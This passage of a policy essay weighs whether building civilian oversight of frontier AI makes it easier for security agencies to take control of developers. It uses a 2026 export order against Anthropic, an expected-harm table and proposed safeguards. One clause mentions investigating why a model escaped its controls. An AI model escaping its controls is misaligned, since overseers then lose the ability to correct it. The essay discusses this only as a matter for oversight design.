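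The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka observed that the June order took effect with no time for a lawsuit, no administrative process and no negotiated settlement. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* argues that the episode strengthens the case for Congress to pass a framework. A statute could require officials to give notice, state their reasons and hear the company's reply. But a clear statute would also make officials' orders easier to defend in court, so developers would get a hearing more easily but be less likely to win, unless officials broke the statute's rules. The right to object would help developers most against officials who can't give an honest reason for their orders.

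### How long control lasts

Critics can accept that an orderly takeover would be gentler and still prefer a clumsy one, because people resist clumsy orders and courts strike them down. Leicht gives several reasons to expect orderly control to last. He argues that officials often begin with an extreme demand, retreat under criticism and keep a milder version permanently. In 2025 he added that control is hard to reverse once companies depend on defence contracts and the Pentagon has a budget to protect. He also thinks AI could help a government stay in control by monitoring chips and watching for rival developers. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are "stickier" than people expect. They are arguing against writing detailed rules too early, but a security agency that inherited a regulator's staff and procedures would benefit from the same stickiness.

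Critics can't assume that clumsy, improvised control ends when officials withdraw an order. The Commerce Department lifted its order after eighteen days, but the Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, could go only to approved American organisations. These terms, which the company and the department negotiated in private, gave the government a continuing influence over Anthropic's releases that it had not had before.

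Officials can also use a civilian system and emergency powers together. In 2026 Anthropic was subject to a testing agreement, a supply-chain designation and an export order at the same time. An agency could use a regulator's files to decide which company to target, then issue the order under an older law. The public would then get none of the protections the civilian system was supposed to provide.

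Congress could make a takeover harder by declaring a civilian procedure the only lawful way to stop the release of an AI model. A president who went around it would then be acting against the expressed will of Congress, the weakest position in Justice Jackson's framework. The Atlantic Council says of its own proposals that a statute can't stop a future administration from acting differently, but would give the courts a clear standard to enforce. Without an exclusivity clause, an AI law mostly adds to the powers officials already have.

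### Comparing the harm

Expected harm is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the harm it does. The earlier cost model estimated a 20 percent chance that officials would take control without civilian oversight. If we give an improvised takeover an invented harm score of 10, its expected harm is 2.0.

If an oversight system makes control easier, and so raises the chance of a takeover from 20 to 30 percent, expected harm stays at 2.0 only if the harm score falls from 10 to about 6.7 (2.0 ÷ 0.3). An orderly takeover that commandeers the system would therefore have to do a third less damage than an improvised one.

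| Situation | Chance of takeover | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No civilian oversight, improvised takeover | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Commandeering, a third less harmful | 30% | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Regulator's files used alongside emergency powers, no gain in restraint | 30% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Commandeering that does more damage | 30% | 12 | 3.6 |
| Same damage, but oversight reassures officials | 12.5% | 12 | 1.5 |

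The last row uses the earlier assumption that reports reassure officials enough to lower the most they would give up for control from 100 to 80. Takeovers then become rare enough that oversight reduces expected harm, even though each takeover is worse. But if the testing agreement with Anthropic is typical, reports may reassure officials much less than that.

The break-even point is harder to reach if the orderly takeover lasts longer. In the earlier example, lower running costs stretched the average takeover from two and a half years to three years and four months. Suppose harm builds up at a steady rate, so that an improvised takeover scoring 10 does 4 points of harm a year. The orderly takeover's break-even score of 6.7 is a third lower, but to stay within it over the longer period, it could do no more than 2 points of harm a year, half the improvised rate.

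In a crisis so severe that officials would take over regardless of the drawbacks for them, civilian oversight would not change the chance of a takeover, so having it would be better if it reduced the harm at all. People who think a takeover is inevitable, as Leicht does, should therefore care mostly about how damaging it would be. The takeover objection is strongest in less extreme cases, where officials are undecided and slightly smaller drawbacks could persuade them.

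These scores exclude the ordinary benefits of oversight, such as catching a dangerous model before anyone misuses it. In the worst row, oversight adds 1.6 points of expected harm, but it would still be worthwhile if it prevented more harm than that from accidents. The scores also count every takeover as harmful overall, although a government might take control to stop a real disaster.

### What would a later controller inherit?

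A legislature can affect both numbers through what it builds. Some advocates of AI oversight saw the danger early. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explored how governments could use their influence over advanced chips to monitor and restrict AI development. They admitted that greater central control over computing power "carries serious risks". They warned that kill switches could be manipulated, large collections of data would attract attackers, and powerful companies might try to use the state for their own ends. They also cited historical cases in which centralised power suppressed dissent.

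They recommended five safeguards:

- Leave small-scale computing and chips that aren't for AI alone. They estimated that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022.
- Collect as little private information as possible.
- Restrict computing power in advance only when the possible harm is too great to put right afterwards.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
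- Limit, preferably by statute, what regulators can control, what information they can request and which companies they can supervise. Back this up with public consultation, judicial review, internal inspectors, whistleblower protection and public reports.

Most of these safeguards do more to restrain a regulator that goes too far than to stop another part of government from taking it over. Sastry and colleagues included national-security officials among the policymakers who might use their ideas. Proposals since 2024 deal more directly with who holds which power.

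Third-party evaluators would keep technical knowledge outside government. A security agency that took over a regulator would inherit the evaluators' reports but would have to persuade or compel the evaluators themselves to help. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He has a point about weapons-related tests that rely on classified information. The evaluators' independence would also be limited, because even the leading proposals for private regulation need a government office to license the private regulators, as Winter and Bullock note. Whoever controlled that office could withdraw the licences of evaluators who refused to cooperate, so a law should list the grounds for withdrawal and let evaluators appeal.

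If a civilian regulator collected minimal data, a security agency that later took over would have less to use. Sastry and colleagues suggested that new hardware and software might one day let a company prove that a computation followed the rules while sending the regulator a single bit of information, in effect a yes or no. A security agency could do little with those answers. But engineers still have to show that such systems work securely, and investigators can't learn from one bit why a model escaped its controls.

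Winter and Bullock, by contrast, want agencies to set up channels for sharing sensitive information across government before an emergency, and they prefer federal reporting because states generally can't process detailed reports securely. Both ideas would help officials respond quickly to a real disaster, but they would also give security agencies the easiest route to the data. A legislature could compromise by allowing agencies to share warnings about a specific danger but not the underlying files.

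They also want an agency to define which models count as "frontier" so that the definition keeps up with the technology. The Federal Communications Commission used similar flexibility to extend the wiretap law to broadband. A legislature could let the agency raise a threshold on its own but require a vote to lower it. That would slow the response if a small, cheap model turned out to be dangerous.

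A security agency that took over an oversight body with power only to investigate and report would gain information but very little command over developers. Leicht likes the example of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can issue subpoenas but can't regulate. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a similar proposal, the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation. It could not make or enforce rules, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings. But the board also couldn't stop a dangerous release, so worried officials might still turn to emergency powers.

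Gottheimer's own bill takes the opposite approach. The American AI Security Act, which he and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make developers give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have thirty days to review each model, with a possible thirty-day extension, and release would generally depend on following its recommendations. This would be a takeover by statute, since a security agency would gain power over releases without anyone having to commandeer a civilian regulator. The bill does protect developers against endless delay by letting them release a model if the government misses its deadline. Leicht's worry about slow tests suggests that any review, civilian or military, should include a similar rule.

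Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it, are riskier for a whole oversight system than for emergency orders. The Atlantic Council proposes that an order suspending public access to a model should expire after thirty days unless officials produce new evidence. The June order lasted only eighteen days, so this limit would not have shortened it, but it would stop a similar order from becoming permanent by default. If the whole oversight system expired, officials would lose the civilian option but keep the export-control law they used against Anthropic.

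Split custody means dividing information and powers among bodies that must agree before anyone can act. The Atlantic Council suggests that the Commerce Department's testing centre should review models, and that the department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only after a written finding from the centre. This would force officials to explain themselves, but both bodies answer to the same secretary, who could press the centre for the finding he wanted. The split would be stronger if a judge also had to approve any restriction. If information that companies voluntarily give the centre can lead to a ban, they may stop sharing it, so the Atlantic Council argues that the triggers for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

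Legislative audits would let Congress see how officials were using their powers while it could still object. The Atlantic Council proposes that the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses receive a written finding of broad, continuing harm within forty-eight hours of an emergency order. The intelligence committees can read classified evidence, and the commerce committees are less likely to treat every question as a national security matter. Under this rule, legislators would have learned the government's reasons for the June order more than two weeks before the government relented. Audits work best when the president's opponents control Congress, as they will from January 2027. A law written now should also let the minority party demand records, because a future president's allies may not want to see them.

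Whistleblowers could tell auditors what officials leave out. Winter and Bullock support a bill that would protect AI employees who report serious dangers to an appropriate government agency. Leicht would also protect people working on projects that developers share with the defence establishment. An employee who discovered that a security agency was misusing a regulator's access would need a protected route to Congress, because reporting it to another part of the executive might only warn the people responsible.

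Winter and Bullock also suggest limiting the damage after a takeover by allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. They left out any broad expansion of emergency powers like the Defense Production Act because of the risk of abuse. Refusals built into a model could protect the public even if every regulator had failed. But the appeals court that upheld Anthropic's designation treated training a model to refuse some tasks as a form of manipulation that could justify excluding its maker. Congress would have to protect developers who build in lawful refusals before they could safely do so.
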